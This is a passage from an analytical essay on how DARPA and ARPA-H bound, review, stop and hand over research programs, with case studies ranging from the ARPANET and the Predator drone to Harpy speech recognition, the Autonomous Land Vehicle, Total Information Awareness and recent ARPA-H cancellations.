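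DARPA's support for RNA medicines, which give the body instructions for making a protein, also came through a bounded program. In October 2013 Moderna, then a young company, announced a DARPA award of up to $25 million for up to five years, following a small exploratory grant earlier that year. The award was meant to fund the development and human testing of RNA drugs that make the body produce antibodies against infectious diseases and biological weapons. In 2019 Moderna reported that volunteers given one of these drugs had produced antibodies against chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes.

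Moderna became famous instead for the Covid-19 vaccine that US regulators authorised in December 2020. DARPA's money was a small part of what the vaccine cost, since another federal agency committed nearly $1 billion to its development. The technology also drew on research by Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania, who showed in 2005 how to alter RNA so that it provoked less of an immune reaction. DARPA had not funded that discovery or planned the vaccine, but its program helped advance RNA medicines in the years between.

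The ARPANET is harder to classify. Robert Taylor, who became head of the computing office in 1966, had three terminals in his room because he used three different computers. According to History of Computer Communications' *Planning the ARPANET*, several ARPA-funded groups had by then built their own time-sharing systems, and Taylor thought the obvious next step was to connect them. Lawrence Roberts wrote the program plan, dated 3 June 1968. In a passage quoted in Living Internet's *Lawrence Roberts Manages The ARPANET Program*, he promised that the network would let thousands of users share resources.

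In its official history of the ARPANET, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) listed two objectives, which were to learn how to connect computers so that they could interact in many different ways and to make computer research more productive by sharing resources. Neither has an obvious finishing point, but ARPA planned an experimental network of only about 15 sites. *The ARPA Network* explains that this would be large enough to be useful and to test the system properly.

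BBN's first contract, worth about $1 million, was much more definite than the objectives. According to the Good Science Project, many people in the field did not bid because they thought no one could meet the specifications. BBN had equipment running on site nine months after winning the contract, and ARPA gave it a lot of freedom in how to do the work. Alexander McKenzie, who worked on the network at BBN, recalled that the company did not have to file monthly spending reports and could choose a Honeywell computer that was good enough without inviting bids from other manufacturers.

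ARPA also had an easier handover than most programs, because its own researchers were the network's first users and it didn't need a military commander to adopt it. In 1975 it transferred operation of the network to another defence agency. By then Kahn and Vinton Cerf had devised the protocol that let separate networks communicate and became the basis of the internet. The National Science Foundation later paid to extend networks to many more universities.

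The Predator drone took the longest to develop. In 1978 the aircraft designer Abraham Karem proposed a drone that could stay in the air for very long periods, but the DARPA manager he pitched it to did not pursue it. Fossum overruled the manager and paid for the work from his own office's funds, as part of a set of studies meant to generate new ideas. The goal was a drone that could fly at 90,000 feet for five days. Karem used his own money to build prototypes of a drone, Albatross, and DARPA supported the flight tests. In 1984 DARPA began a program to build a larger version, Amber, which flew in 1986.

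Amber worked well, but after DARPA transferred it to the Navy in 1987, the Navy preferred to spend its money on other things. Karem's company failed, and General Atomics eventually bought it. At General Atomics, Karem developed a simpler model for export, the Gnat 750, which the CIA also bought. When the Pentagon urgently needed surveillance over Bosnia in the 1990s, General Atomics enlarged the Gnat into the Predator under a scheme that limited the schedule and relied on mature technology. The company delivered the Predator for trials in six months, and it was flying over Bosnia a year after its first flight. The military later armed it with missiles in Afghanistan.

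Each of these stages had limits, but the drone's path from Karem's pitch to Bosnia took about 17 years. For several of those years, no DARPA program supported the idea, and a company kept it alive. The decision to drop Amber in 1987 seems to have stopped a project that would have worked. Cheney and Van Atta note that existing drones met the armed forces' stated requirements at the time, so officials had a reason not to buy Amber.

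The table compares the four cases with Licklider's block grants.

| | Goal | Time | Money | Authority | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have Blue | Clear | Limited | Limited | Air Force decided on use | Yes, but few people knew of it |
| Moderna award | Clear but broad | Up to five years | Up to $25m | Regulators decided on use | Yes, by withholding later money |
| ARPANET | Clear for BBN's contract, broad for the program | Short first contract, longer program | Limited, with light accounting | BBN had wide freedom | Yes |
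| Amber and Predator | Clear in the later programs | Limited in each program, about 17 years in all | Limited in each program, with private money in between | Armed forces decided on use | Yes, and the Navy used it |
| Licklider's block grants | Broad | Long-running | Fixed sums with few conditions | Researchers had wide freedom | Yes, by not renewing |

### Patronage or discipline

Lazowska and Patterson argued in *Science* in 2005 that long-term support for university research had produced the foundations of modern computing, and that Tether's policies put that support at risk. They thought DARPA was giving up large, unexpected results for smaller ones it could schedule. Email is an example of an unexpected result. According to the House Committee on Science, its early forms came out of 1960s research on letting many people share an expensive computer. A manager who held those researchers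 strictly to their milestones might have stopped them from pursuing it.

McKenzie made a similar case from a contractor's point of view. He thought ARPA had done well in the 1970s by finding the smartest people interested in a problem and giving them relative freedom. He believed later rules made the government better at accounting for small sums but worse at getting results.

Defenders of discipline can reply that the early programs were less loose than people remember. *DARPA Internet Development*, in DARPA: 50 Years of Bridging the Gap, recounts that Licklider sent his researchers a memo in April 1963 because he feared they would build incompatible systems. The heads of the early computing office also chose many of the goals themselves and hired program managers to carry them out, so those managers had less say over goals than many do today. Azoulay and colleagues add that DARPA has required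 quarterly progress reports in both its loose and strict periods.

Strict directors have had famous successes too. One was Have Blue, under Heilmeier. Another was Tether's Grand Challenge, which offered $2 million to whoever built a driverless vehicle that could cover about 100 miles of desert in under ten hours. The contest had a set date, a fixed prize and a test anyone could understand. Stanford's car won in October 2005, and several people from the competing teams later led the development of driverless cars. Under Tether, DARPA also started a program to build artificial arms controlled by thought, which Gilliam calls one of the agency's most ambitious ever.

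These examples make it hard to argue that discipline prevents ambitious work, but they are better evidence for goals and deliverables than for frequent reviews. Lockheed's engineers had a goal, a contract and a flight test, and BBN's had a network to deliver. Neither case shows that a review every six to nine months would have helped. BBN finished its first installation in nine months, so a review on Tether's schedule might have come at about the same time as the equipment. An agency could set similar limits and still leave its performers alone for long stretches.

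The two sides also partly explain different things. Definite contracts explain well how BBN built a network and Lockheed built an aircraft, but patronage better explains why Taylor had several groups of computer scientists with time-sharing systems to connect. Fuchs doubts that the complaints under Tether showed that DARPA was "dead", since each generation of directors has changed the agency's goals and rules. But if DARPA moves away from patronage, someone else has to provide it, and the House committee heard that the National Science Foundation was struggling to do so. The foundation's approval rate for computing proposals had fallen to 16%.

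These four cases can't give a success rate, because they were chosen only for being famous. Suppose DARPA had run 1,000 programs, 900 of them bounded, and three of its four great successes came from the bounded ones. Then one in 300 bounded programs would have succeeded, compared with one in 100 of the looser ones, even though most of the famous results came from bounded programs. Outsiders can't replace these invented figures with real ones, because DARPA has let very few researchers into its archives.

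Cheney and Van Atta warn of the same problem in their nine cases. DARPA publicises its successes more than its failures, and managers talk more freely about programs that are already public, so well-known programs may differ from the rest. In the 1970s, before it backed Karem, DARPA successfully developed and tested small drones that few people outside the field have heard of. The Army based a drone called Aquila on them, but kept adding requirements until its weight and cost got out of control, and the project failed. DARPA's part of that work was about as disciplined as its work on Amber.

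A few famous cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Have Blue shows that a tightly bounded program can produce a radical invention. The ARPANET is evidence that an agency would lose something by funding only such programs. BBN could start connecting computers within nine months because other researchers had spent years building systems worth connecting, on grants with no such deadline.

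## Can a program meet its milestones and miss its aim?

Yes, as happened in two of DARPA's computing programs. In 1976 a system called Harpy met a speech-understanding target that a group of scientists had set five years earlier, but DARPA ended the program. In November 1987 a driverless vehicle went faster than its milestone required, but DARPA cancelled it within six months. A program can also deliver the technology it promised but struggle to find users.

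AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for meeting the letter of a test without achieving what the test was meant to measure. They mostly study it in software. "Gaming" can be an unfair word in research programs, because a team may simply be delivering what its contract requires.

### A test narrower than the aim

Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, started Speech Understanding Research in 1971. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Roberts wanted a computer that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Licklider and the AI pioneer Allen Newell, proposed 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year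 project to follow.

Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built Harpy and first demonstrated it in September 1976. The table compares Harpy with the target as Reddy describes it in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*.

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many | Men and women, with sound templates made for each speaker |
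| Subject | One limited task | Finding documents |
| Errors of meaning | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing needed | About 300 million instructions per second of speech | Roughly a tenth of that |

Harpy's builders combined the vocabulary, the grammar and the ways words run together into one large network that covered every sentence a user was allowed to say. Each path through the network was one way of pronouncing one of those sentences. When somebody spoke, Harpy matched the sounds against the network from left to right. At each step it kept the best path and any others that matched nearly as well, and dropped the rest, a method called beam search. It never went back to a dropped path, which made it fast.

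The restricted grammar made the problem much smaller. If a speaker can choose any of 1,000 words at each point in a sentence, there are a million billion possible five-word sentences. If the grammar allows only 30 words at each point, there are about 24 million. A machine can often pick the right one from the sounds alone, without any information about what the speaker wants to find out.

Carnegie Mellon's other system, Hearsay-II, was closer to what most people would call understanding. It had separate modules for different kinds of knowledge, such as sounds and grammar, which exchanged tentative results through a common store called a blackboard. Its designers wanted it to respond sensibly even when a sentence broke the expected rules. It got the meaning wrong 16% of the time with the same simple grammar as Harpy, and 26% with a more complex one. It was also 2 to 20 times slower. Hearsay-II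 therefore missed the 10% limit, which Harpy, a less ambitious design that avoided the hardest part of the problem, met easily.

Other teams had described the aim much more broadly than the test did. In *Progress in Speech Understanding Research at SRI*, Walker (1975) wrote of a system that could hold a conversation with a human operator about a particular subject. His team was working on how the meaning of a sentence depends on what people have already said, which the numerical target did not require. SRI developed its system jointly with another company, and nobody ever tested it.

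Critics objected that Harpy had almost no knowledge of language. There was also a more basic dispute about the test itself, because nobody had settled at the start exactly how to run it. Some researchers, including managers at DARPA, concluded that the program had failed, and the agency did not fund the second five years. Even people close to the program describe the target differently. Reddy's version required many speakers. Steve Crocker, who oversaw the program's first years, remembered "standard American male broadcast speech", in a message quoted by Gilmore (2020), in *Historical Tracing from Concept to Reality over 5 decades?*

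Reddy defended the program as one of the few in AI to fulfill a five-year prediction on time and within budget. He was judging his own group's work, but his figures support him. The written target did not require conversation, so it would be unfair to accuse Harpy's builders of dodging it.

Crocker saw a traceable line from the program to Siri and Alexa. Part of that line runs through Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system by James Baker. Harpy adapted Dragon's network. Dragon used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each likely to produce certain sounds. The computer can then search for the most probable sequence of words. James and Janet Baker founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and in 1997 the company launched a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary that ran on ordinary computers. Beam search also remained a standard method for decades.

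The critics were right that Harpy understood very little, but statistical methods that didn't rely on understanding led to a useful product sooner. If DARPA had tested real conversation in 1976, it would probably have seen every team fail and learned less about which method to pursue. The narrow target was a sensible first step, but DARPA made a mistake by not specifying whether the second five years depended on that target or on the larger ambition behind it.

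### Demonstrations that crowd out research

DARPA returned to speech research in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing, a much larger program that spent about $1 billion over ten years in pursuit of machine intelligence. DARPA commissioned a history of the program but withdrew the money before the historians, Roland and Shiman, had finished. They found more and better documents in the homes of former employees than they got from the agency. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces many of the program's troubles to a disagreement between two officials that the plan never resolved.

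Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together and then see what they made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted machines he could describe to generals and members of Congress. He also believed the need to build them would advance the research. The October 1983 plan followed Cooper's approach and promised one application for each of the main military services.

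| Application | What DARPA planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle (Army) | Scouting trips of 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate (Air Force) | A talking assistant that would watch the aircraft's systems, assess threats and revise plans | DARPA cancelled it after it had produced some useful components |
| Battle management (Navy) | Software to assess forces and help officers plan | The Navy got two systems that it used for planning and analysis |

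Cooper also insisted on a chart of milestones running from 1984 to 1993. Kahn supplied the dates after asking experts where their fields might be in five or ten years, but only on condition that nobody's name appeared on the plan. The schedule was flawed because work on the applications began at the same time as the research that was supposed to make them possible. Engineers had to design around existing technology unless they could count on a breakthrough arriving on schedule, and a result that predictable was hardly a breakthrough.

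The land vehicle was the furthest from its goal. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need to carry out at least 10 billion instructions a second, when existing computers could carry out 30 to 40 million. Clint Kelly, who organised the vehicle program, asked vision researchers for a reasonable schedule, decided that their answers were too cautious and added about 20%. They objected, and the two sides compromised on a schedule that Kelly still thought too easy and the researchers too hard.

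In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract to Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, for $10.6 million over three and a half years. A separate group of universities and companies, managed from another DARPA office by Ronald Ohlander, was to develop better vision software and test it on the vehicle. DARPA then added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first planned one. Some of the vision researchers did not have contracts until that August or even the following year, so Martin Marietta had to start with parts it could buy.

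For its first demonstration, the vehicle had to follow a fairly straight paved road for a kilometre, and the rules allowed it to drive without vision for a quarter of the way. It covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace, and steered by vision for 870 of them. This was a real achievement, and DARPA said that no autonomous vehicle had previously reached even a hundredth of that speed. But each success brought a new deadline, and by the end of the year DARPA had added another annual demonstration.

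Roland and Shiman call the result "the tyranny of the demonstration". Getting software to recognise a road proved much harder than anyone had expected. It worked one day and failed the next, depending on shadows, the height of the sun, and the dirt that heavy vehicles had tracked onto the tarmac. Martin Marietta needed software that worked on its own test road by a certain date. One program it used ran quickly because it assumed that the ground was flat, but it was useless on hills. A subcontractor's software for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company couldn't test it in a car park.

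The demonstrations also took up time on the vehicle. The team ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration. The researchers who were supposed to try their software on the vehicle found that its computers did not run the operating system they used, and Martin Marietta's staff had little time to help them convert their software. Work on recognising a scene more accurately went best at low speed, but the team needed to drive faster to meet its milestones.

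Carnegie Mellon's researchers asked for their own vehicle and got a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab. In its first tests, it moved at ten centimetres a second with graduate students on board. This would have made a poor demonstration, but it let the students see what the software was doing. Because no milestone depended on the van, they could also try ideas that were likely to fail.

On 5 November 1987 Martin Marietta's vehicle averaged 14 km/h, 4 km/h more than its milestone required, and steered around plastic dustbins in the road. The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the program. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven". He said Martin Marietta was spending much of its time looking for existing techniques it could put together for a show. DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle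 to researchers as a shared test bed. Few accepted, and the test bed was hard to justify at $3–4 million a year. DARPA cancelled the program in April 1988.

Kanade had an interest in the outcome because his university ran the rival vehicle. Martin Marietta was also not solely to blame. Gilliam writes that the company pressed DARPA for precise benchmarks and then met them with as little new technology as it could, but he adds that many of the university researchers cared more about interesting algorithms than about making the vehicle work. The 1984 competition law made this worse by preventing Ohlander from agreeing with the researchers beforehand on who would do what.

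The demonstrations left some room for new research. By the end of 1986, software from Carnegie Mellon was reaching the vehicle. The following summer, a team from Hughes, another contractor, used the vehicle for what Roland and Shiman describe as the first cross-country drive in which an autonomous vehicle chose its own route. It steered around gullies, bushes and rocks using a digital map and its own sensors. This was much closer to the original aim than a faster lap of a paved road would have been.

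Even without the demonstrations, the vehicle would almost certainly have missed its goal of 60 km/h across country. As late as 1991, Carnegie Mellon's researchers believed that no single vision system could handle every kind of road, let alone open ground. The demonstrations used up time and money that researchers could have spent learning more about this problem. The milestones also gave DARPA poor warning, because the vehicle kept passing them up to the week the agency abandoned them.

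DARPA kept paying for Navlab. A successor, built on an Army vehicle, reached 62 miles per hour on the highway. It used neural networks, a technique that Strategic Computing had discounted. By 1995 Carnegie Mellon had built five Navlabs, and DARPA had started new programs on unmanned ground vehicles, this time with the Army's money and support.

Results elsewhere in Strategic Computing were uneven. Speech recognition beat its numerical targets. Vision did much worse. DARPA also gave up on a general-purpose tool for building expert systems, which are programs that apply an expert's rules to a narrow subject. By the end of the 1980s, the agency had turned from machine intelligence to faster computers. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA swept the program under the carpet and that Congress never asked what became of the original promises.

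Defenders of Strategic Computing say that DART, a tool for planning the movement of troops and supplies, was so valuable in the 1991 Gulf War that it repaid everything the program had spent on AI. The historians Roland and Shiman repeat this claim without giving a calculation. DART was also not among the three applications in the plan, so even if the claim is true, it justifies funding the research more than it justifies writing the milestones. Roland and Shiman conclude that the program failed to achieve machine intelligence but probably used its money as well as any government research program, and better than most.

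### A result in search of a user

The Army never had much reason to want the land vehicle, since it had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target on a battlefield. He had mistaken an experiment for a weapon, but his reaction shows how little the Army had to do with the work.

The Navy's battle management system started very differently. The Navy wrote the requirements, and the developers worked in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor. Their test version received the same data as the headquarters but could not interfere with real operations. Experienced officers tried each version and told the developers what to change, and the fleet came to use the test version as a working tool. Roland and Shiman judge the system the most successful of the original applications.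 The Navy's involvement doesn't fully explain its success, because the task was also easier. Planning with a fixed set of rules suited the AI of the time much better than driving did.

DARPA began Revolutionizing Prosthetics in 2006 with an obvious group of users, the American soldiers who had lost arms in Iraq and Afghanistan. Many of them had little better than a hook, and DARPA wanted an artificial arm that its wearer could control almost as naturally as a real one. Inventor Dean Kamen's company, DEKA, built an arm that could reach the market fairly soon. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University led work on a more ambitious arm, which volunteers with brain implants have since moved by thought in laboratory studies.

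The Food and Drug Administration allowed DEKA's arm onto the market in May 2014, about eight years after the program began. Another company, Mobius Bionics, announced in 2016 that it would sell it as the LUKE arm. By the standards of this section that is a good outcome, because the arm worked and a regulator accepted it. But clearance only permits sales, and an amputee may still find an advanced arm too heavy, too expensive or too much trouble to charge every night, and go back to a prosthetic hook. To judge the program by its aim, we would need to know how many people still wear the arm a year or two after getting it, and what they can do with it that they couldn't do before.

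In 2015 GAO tried to establish how often DARPA's results reach users by reviewing 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. It could not report a reliable rate because DARPA did not consistently define or assess transition, the handover of a result to someone who will use it. GAO then studied a random sample of ten programs and found that the two most important influences on transition were demand from the military or a commercial market, and a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally evident when a program started.

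Ten programs are enough to suggest what helps a program reach users, but far too few to measure how often programs do. If five of the ten had reached users, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The sample also included only successfully completed programs, so it could not show how demand affects programs that DARPA stops.

The Potomac Institute had come to a much more flattering conclusion in its 2001 study for DARPA. It counted more than 120 products or technologies that had reached the military in about forty years, roughly three a year, and called this record excellent. Of those from the 1990s, about 60% went straight to the military's buying organisations, 30% through a company that put in its own money, and 10% through a military laboratory.

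But the institute compiled a list of successes and did not try to document all the failures. Whether three products a year is a good record depends on how many programs the agency started each year. The count also included products that a large development program had adopted, so a technology could be counted before any soldier had used it.

### What DARPA changed

When DARPA resumed funding speech recognition in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed in advance how to evaluate the work. DARPA and the government's standards bureau, now NIST, ran annual tests on carefully designed tasks. Groups that were not DARPA contractors, including AT&T and Cambridge University, also took part. According to the National Research Council, every team quickly adopted whatever had worked best, and the winning techniques soon appeared in products. But the council also reports that researchers may have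 tried a narrower range of approaches as a result.

The speech recognition results are the best evidence for any of the remedies, though they don't come from a controlled comparison. Speech recognition was one of the few parts of Strategic Computing to beat its targets, but it also benefited from faster computers and better statistical methods. An agreed test can show whether a system has improved, but it doesn't make the problem easier, and vision did badly despite having many public tests.

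Testing a system on material its builders have never seen also helps, because they can't tune it to the answers. Hearsay-II's results came from about 100 sentences in its training data, so its error rate on new sentences may well have been higher. But unseen material would not have answered the main complaint about Harpy, because new sentences from the same small grammar would have been just as easy for it. Testers have to change the task as well as the examples to find out whether a system can do more than the test requires.

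An independent evaluator has similar limits. In the GALE translation program, outside editors scored the teams' work, but whether a team passed could depend on which editors scored it. Joshua Elliott, who ran a program on AI that could assist small teams of people, told Statecraft that he hired one group solely to build a virtual game as a test bed, design the experiments and carry out the evaluations. The groups developing the AI therefore could not design their own tests. But the evaluators still worked for Elliott, who had invented the program and had his own reasons to hope for good results.

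To avoid finishing a program with no user for its results, DARPA says it starts planning the handover before the program launches. But in 2015, GAO found that DARPA treated the handover as a secondary priority and gave program managers little training in it. GAO also found that DARPA's periodic reviews did not regularly examine managers' plans for finding a user. It recommended that DARPA regularly review those plans, improve the training, and share technical data from finished programs more widely.

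The Defense Department rejected most of this advice. It replied that DARPA's director already discussed handovers throughout a program and that managers had an office to help with them. DARPA later gave that office's job to a team reporting directly to the director. By 2018 GAO had closed all three recommendations as not implemented. DARPA's records had been too inconsistent for GAO to calculate a success rate, so it would be hard to tell whether the new team has made any difference.

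DARPA has one respectable reason to resist a stricter rule. The Potomac Institute quotes Neil McElroy as saying in 1957 that the agency he wanted should make sure that "no important thing remains undone because it does not fit somebody's mission". A technology that fits nobody's mission will usually have no committed user at the start. Heilmeier's demand for Air Force backing suited an expensive prototype like Have Blue, but it might have kept DARPA from paying for Karem's first, much cheaper studies of the drone that led to the Predator.

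## Who else can stop a program, and what happens when they do?

Congress, an administration or the company doing the work can end a program even if it is passing its tests. In August 2025, for example, the US health department reportedly cancelled three ARPA-H programs, but ARPA-H announced the launch of one of them three months later.

A stop is technical when it depends on how the research is going, for example when an official ends a heart-printing project because the cells keep dying. It is political when elected officials or their appointees end work because of its purpose, the harm it might do or how well it fits their priorities. A political stop can be proper, since taxpayers fund these agencies and program managers are not elected.

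### Congress and Total Information Awareness

DARPA set up Total Information Awareness in 2002, a few months after the September 11 attacks. The program was meant to search huge collections of records, such as travel bookings and card payments, for patterns that might reveal terrorists preparing an attack. John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, was an awkward choice for a program that needed public trust. He had been President Reagan's national security adviser, and a jury had convicted him of deceiving Congress in the Iran-Contra affair before an appeals court overturned the verdict.

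In early 2003 Congress demanded a report on how Total Information Awareness would affect privacy and restricted the use of its technology. DARPA delivered the report in May and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. That summer, the public learned that Poindexter's office was also planning a market where traders could bet on political events in the Middle East. The Pentagon quickly dropped the market, and Poindexter resigned. In September Congress cut off the program's funding and closed the office.

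The software had not missed a milestone, and some critics worried that it might work. But their objections were also relevant to the research. Suppose 1,000 of the country's 300 million people were terrorists, and the software classified 99% of both terrorists and innocent people correctly. It would flag 990 terrorists and about three million innocent people. A team could therefore report 99% accuracy and still have built something that wasted investigators' time and exposed millions of people to suspicion.

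DARPA's own reviews were poorly suited to catching the risk of misuse, because Heilmeier's questions don't cover it. Congress could ask whether anyone should build the system at all, a question that a manager hired to build it was unlikely to raise.

Congress's shutdown of Total Information Awareness was also narrower than it looked. Congress let some of the office's other research continue, including work on speech and translation that led to the GALE program. It also let intelligence agencies keep developing some of the tools for use on foreigners, and put the details in a classified part of the budget. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that important pieces of the program had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency under new names.

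### What ended at ARPA-H

On 14 February 2025 the Trump administration removed Renee Wegrzyn, ARPA-H's first director, about two and a half years into her job. The Department of Health and Human Services said that agencies' leaders often change to match a new president's priorities, according to Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H director removed by Trump administration*. An acting director ran ARPA-H until Alicia Jackson took over in October.

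BioSpace's *Former DARPA Official Jackson Named ARPA-H Head* recounts an August Politico report, based on eight anonymous sources, that the government had ended several ARPA-H programs worth about $150 million. In a statement that did not mention missed milestones, an HHS spokesperson said that ARPA-H constantly checks that its work is "aligned with Administration priorities" and fits its role among research funders.

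HHS also ended 22 mRNA vaccine contracts that month, worth about $500 million in total. These were not ARPA-H programs, but the agency's chief data officer, Alastair Thomson, resigned over the cancellations, according to Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H data chief departs over disagreement with mRNA vaccine rollback*.

*ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing Fluctuations*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the three cancelled ARPA-H programs as covering hospital cybersecurity, AI for medical imaging and preventive care. *ARPA-H Health Innovation Projects and Initiatives* (October 2025), a list by the medical research advocacy group Research!America, names the programs. The table compares that list with the agency's later announcements and its undated web page *Programs*.

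| Program | Aim | First announced | Later evidence | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INDEX | An exchange for medical images, to train and standardise AI | November 2024 | Absent from ARPA-H's list of programs | Ended |
| HEROES | Payments to groups that reduce heart attacks, severe bleeding after childbirth and similar events in a chosen population | January 2024 | Absent from ARPA-H's list of programs | Ended |
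| UPGRADE | Software that finds and fixes security flaws in hospital equipment | May 2024 | Ten teams announced in November 2025, and listed as current work in April 2026 | Running |

UPGRADE's history is confusing. ARPA-H first announced the program in May 2024, promising more than $50 million. On 20 November 2025, ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* named ten teams and committed up to $43 million, which they would receive only if they met their milestones. It did not mention a cancellation. Jackson told the agency's partners that month that "we're back in business", and GovCIO Media & Research's *New ARPA-H Director Outlines Cybersecurity, Innovation Agenda* presented UPGRADE as a new initiative.

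Research!America's June 2026 list, *ARPA-H Initiatives at a Glance*, still has UPGRADE under "Canceled Programs". That entry is probably left over from the October list, since by June ARPA-H had announced the program's teams and described it to Congress as current work. HHS may have cancelled UPGRADE and then reversed the decision, or the cancellation may never have taken full effect. If the $150 million in cuts that Politico reported included the $50 million for UPGRADE, the lasting cuts were closer to $100 million.

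INDEX was at most nine months old when it ended, so it hadn't reached the progress review that the law requires within 18 months of an award. There could have been good reasons to end both programs. An official might reasonably think that companies should organise the trade in medical images, or that health insurers should pay for preventing heart attacks. The spokesperson may have meant something like this in the remark about ARPA-H's role, but the remark was too vague to check.

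Most of the programs ARPA-H launched under President Biden survived. Research!America still counted twenty of them, apart from UPGRADE, as active in June 2026. The Trump administration has changed the agency more by starting programs than by ending them. ARPA-H launched three programs between Wegrzyn's removal and Jackson's arrival, then fourteen programs and smaller initiatives between November 2025 and early June 2026. In April, Jackson described a shift towards the administration's health agenda, including work on longevity and on rare and neurodegenerative diseases, as Robles (2026) reported in *ARPA-H Refocuses To Embrace MAHA Priorities*.

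### The hubs and the layoffs

ARPA-H had also hired outside organisations to run two hubs, one in the Boston area to connect researchers with investors and one in Dallas to make sure patients and hospitals would want the results. On 30 January 2026 an ARPA-H official sent a stop-work notice to VentureWell, the non-profit that managed the Boston-area hub. The notice said the government intended to end the agreement "in large part or in full", according to GBH's *Feds plan to close ARPA-H hub in Cambridge* (2026). A local congresswoman's office said 59 people at the hub would be directly affected.

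Massachusetts lawmakers gave the administration until 13 February to provide a justification, a briefing and a plan for continuing the hub's work, according to *Moulton, Massachusetts Members Demand Accountability After Trump Administration Moves to Dismantle ARPA-H* (2026), from Seth Moulton's office. ARPA-H called the reports of a closure "false" and said it was only evaluating vendors.

On 20 February ARPA-H announced by email that it was ending both management contracts, as Skinner reported, but would keep offices in Dallas and Boston and deal with its partners more directly. In March it assured the lawmakers that it would stay in Massachusetts. They welcomed the promise in *Moulton, Trahan, and Other Massachusetts Delegation Members Issue Statement on ARPA-H Commitment* (2026), a statement from Seth Moulton's office that does not include the justification they had asked for. Pressure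 from Congress may have helped keep the Massachusetts office open, but it did not save the management contract.

It will be hard to tell whether the new arrangement is better. ARPA-H used to count how many of its programs, projects and initiatives used the hubs, and the figure for fiscal year 2025 was 18. In its April 2026 budget request, ARPA-H marked that measure "Discontinued".

ARPA-H also laid off at least 15 employees the week the President signed its $1.5 billion budget for 2026. That was about one in eight of the 121 staff counted in HHS's government shutdown plan, so the agency shrank even though its budget had not. ARPA-H does have some protection against an accidental stop. The same plan shows that all its staff could keep working if Congress failed to pass a budget on time, because the money Congress gave it in 2024 and 2025 lasts for three years.

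### When the performer walks away

A performer can also end a program, as Boeing did with the XS-1. DARPA wanted an uncrewed spaceplane that could launch ten times in ten days, put a satellite weighing more than 3,000 pounds into orbit, and cost less than $5 million a flight. It paid three teams for designs, and in 2017 it chose Boeing to build and fly the vehicle. DARPA committed up to $146 million, and Boeing agreed to invest its own money.

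The engine did well in July 2018, when engineers fired it ten times in ten days on a test stand. But in January 2020 Boeing announced it was leaving the program immediately and would spend the money on other projects. DARPA said the work had revealed no technical obstacle to the spaceplane. Boeing was losing heavily at the time because regulators had grounded its 737 MAX airliner, though it did not give this as its reason for leaving. SpaceX was also landing and reusing its rocket boosters by then, which probably weakened the business case for a new launcher.

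DARPA could not easily give the job to somebody else. It had narrowed the field to one team, and the two losing teams had spent almost three years on other things. A hidden drawback of downselecting is that the last remaining team gains the power to end the program.

Cost sharing made it easier for Boeing to leave. Funders like cost sharing because a company that puts in its own money has a reason to control costs. But the company also has a reason to keep reconsidering whether the project is worth the money, and its decision depends on its other products and its shareholders. A cheap spaceplane might have benefited the public a lot even if it was a poor investment for Boeing.

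### Programs that nobody stops

The opposite failure, continuing a program that should have ended, is harder to document because nobody announces it and managers can always describe the latest disappointment as a delay. ARPA-E's records show that most projects rated red were allowed to continue, but some of them recovered, so the records don't show how many should have ended.

DARPA's research on hafnium is probably the closest case. In 1999 a team led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine could make a rare form of hafnium release its stored energy much faster than usual. If true, this might lead to an extremely powerful bomb. In 2001 physicists working at Argonne National Laboratory tried a far more intense X-ray source and saw no such effect. DARPA still went on to fund work on the idea, and set up a panel to study how to produce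 the hafnium. The journalist Sharon Weinberger later wrote a critical book about the affair, *Imaginary Weapons*.

Even this is not a clear example, because the test at Argonne was not one of DARPA's milestones, and Collins disputed the result. DARPA could argue that a small chance of such a weapon justified a little more research, especially if a rival might build it first, but the same argument would justify continuing almost any program. There is no well-documented case of DARPA or ARPA-H continuing or renaming a program after it had clearly failed its own final tests. That may be because such cases are rare, or because the agencies publish so little about their reviews.

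### An agency without independence

Outside authorities can also weaken an agency without cancelling anything. In 2002 Congress created HSARPA, a copy of DARPA for the new Department of Homeland Security, and authorised a $500 million fund for it to run. But Congress placed HSARPA inside the department's science directorate, whose head controlled the budget, so HSARPA never independently controlled anything close to $500 million.

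The Department of Homeland Security had urgent problems, such as screening luggage and protecting borders, and much of HSARPA's money went to technology that people could use soon. That was a reasonable priority for a new security department, but the opposite of an ARPA's purpose. In 2006 a new head of the department's Science and Technology Directorate reduced HSARPA to a small unit for riskier ideas. Later reorganisations gave its name to much of the directorate's ordinary research.

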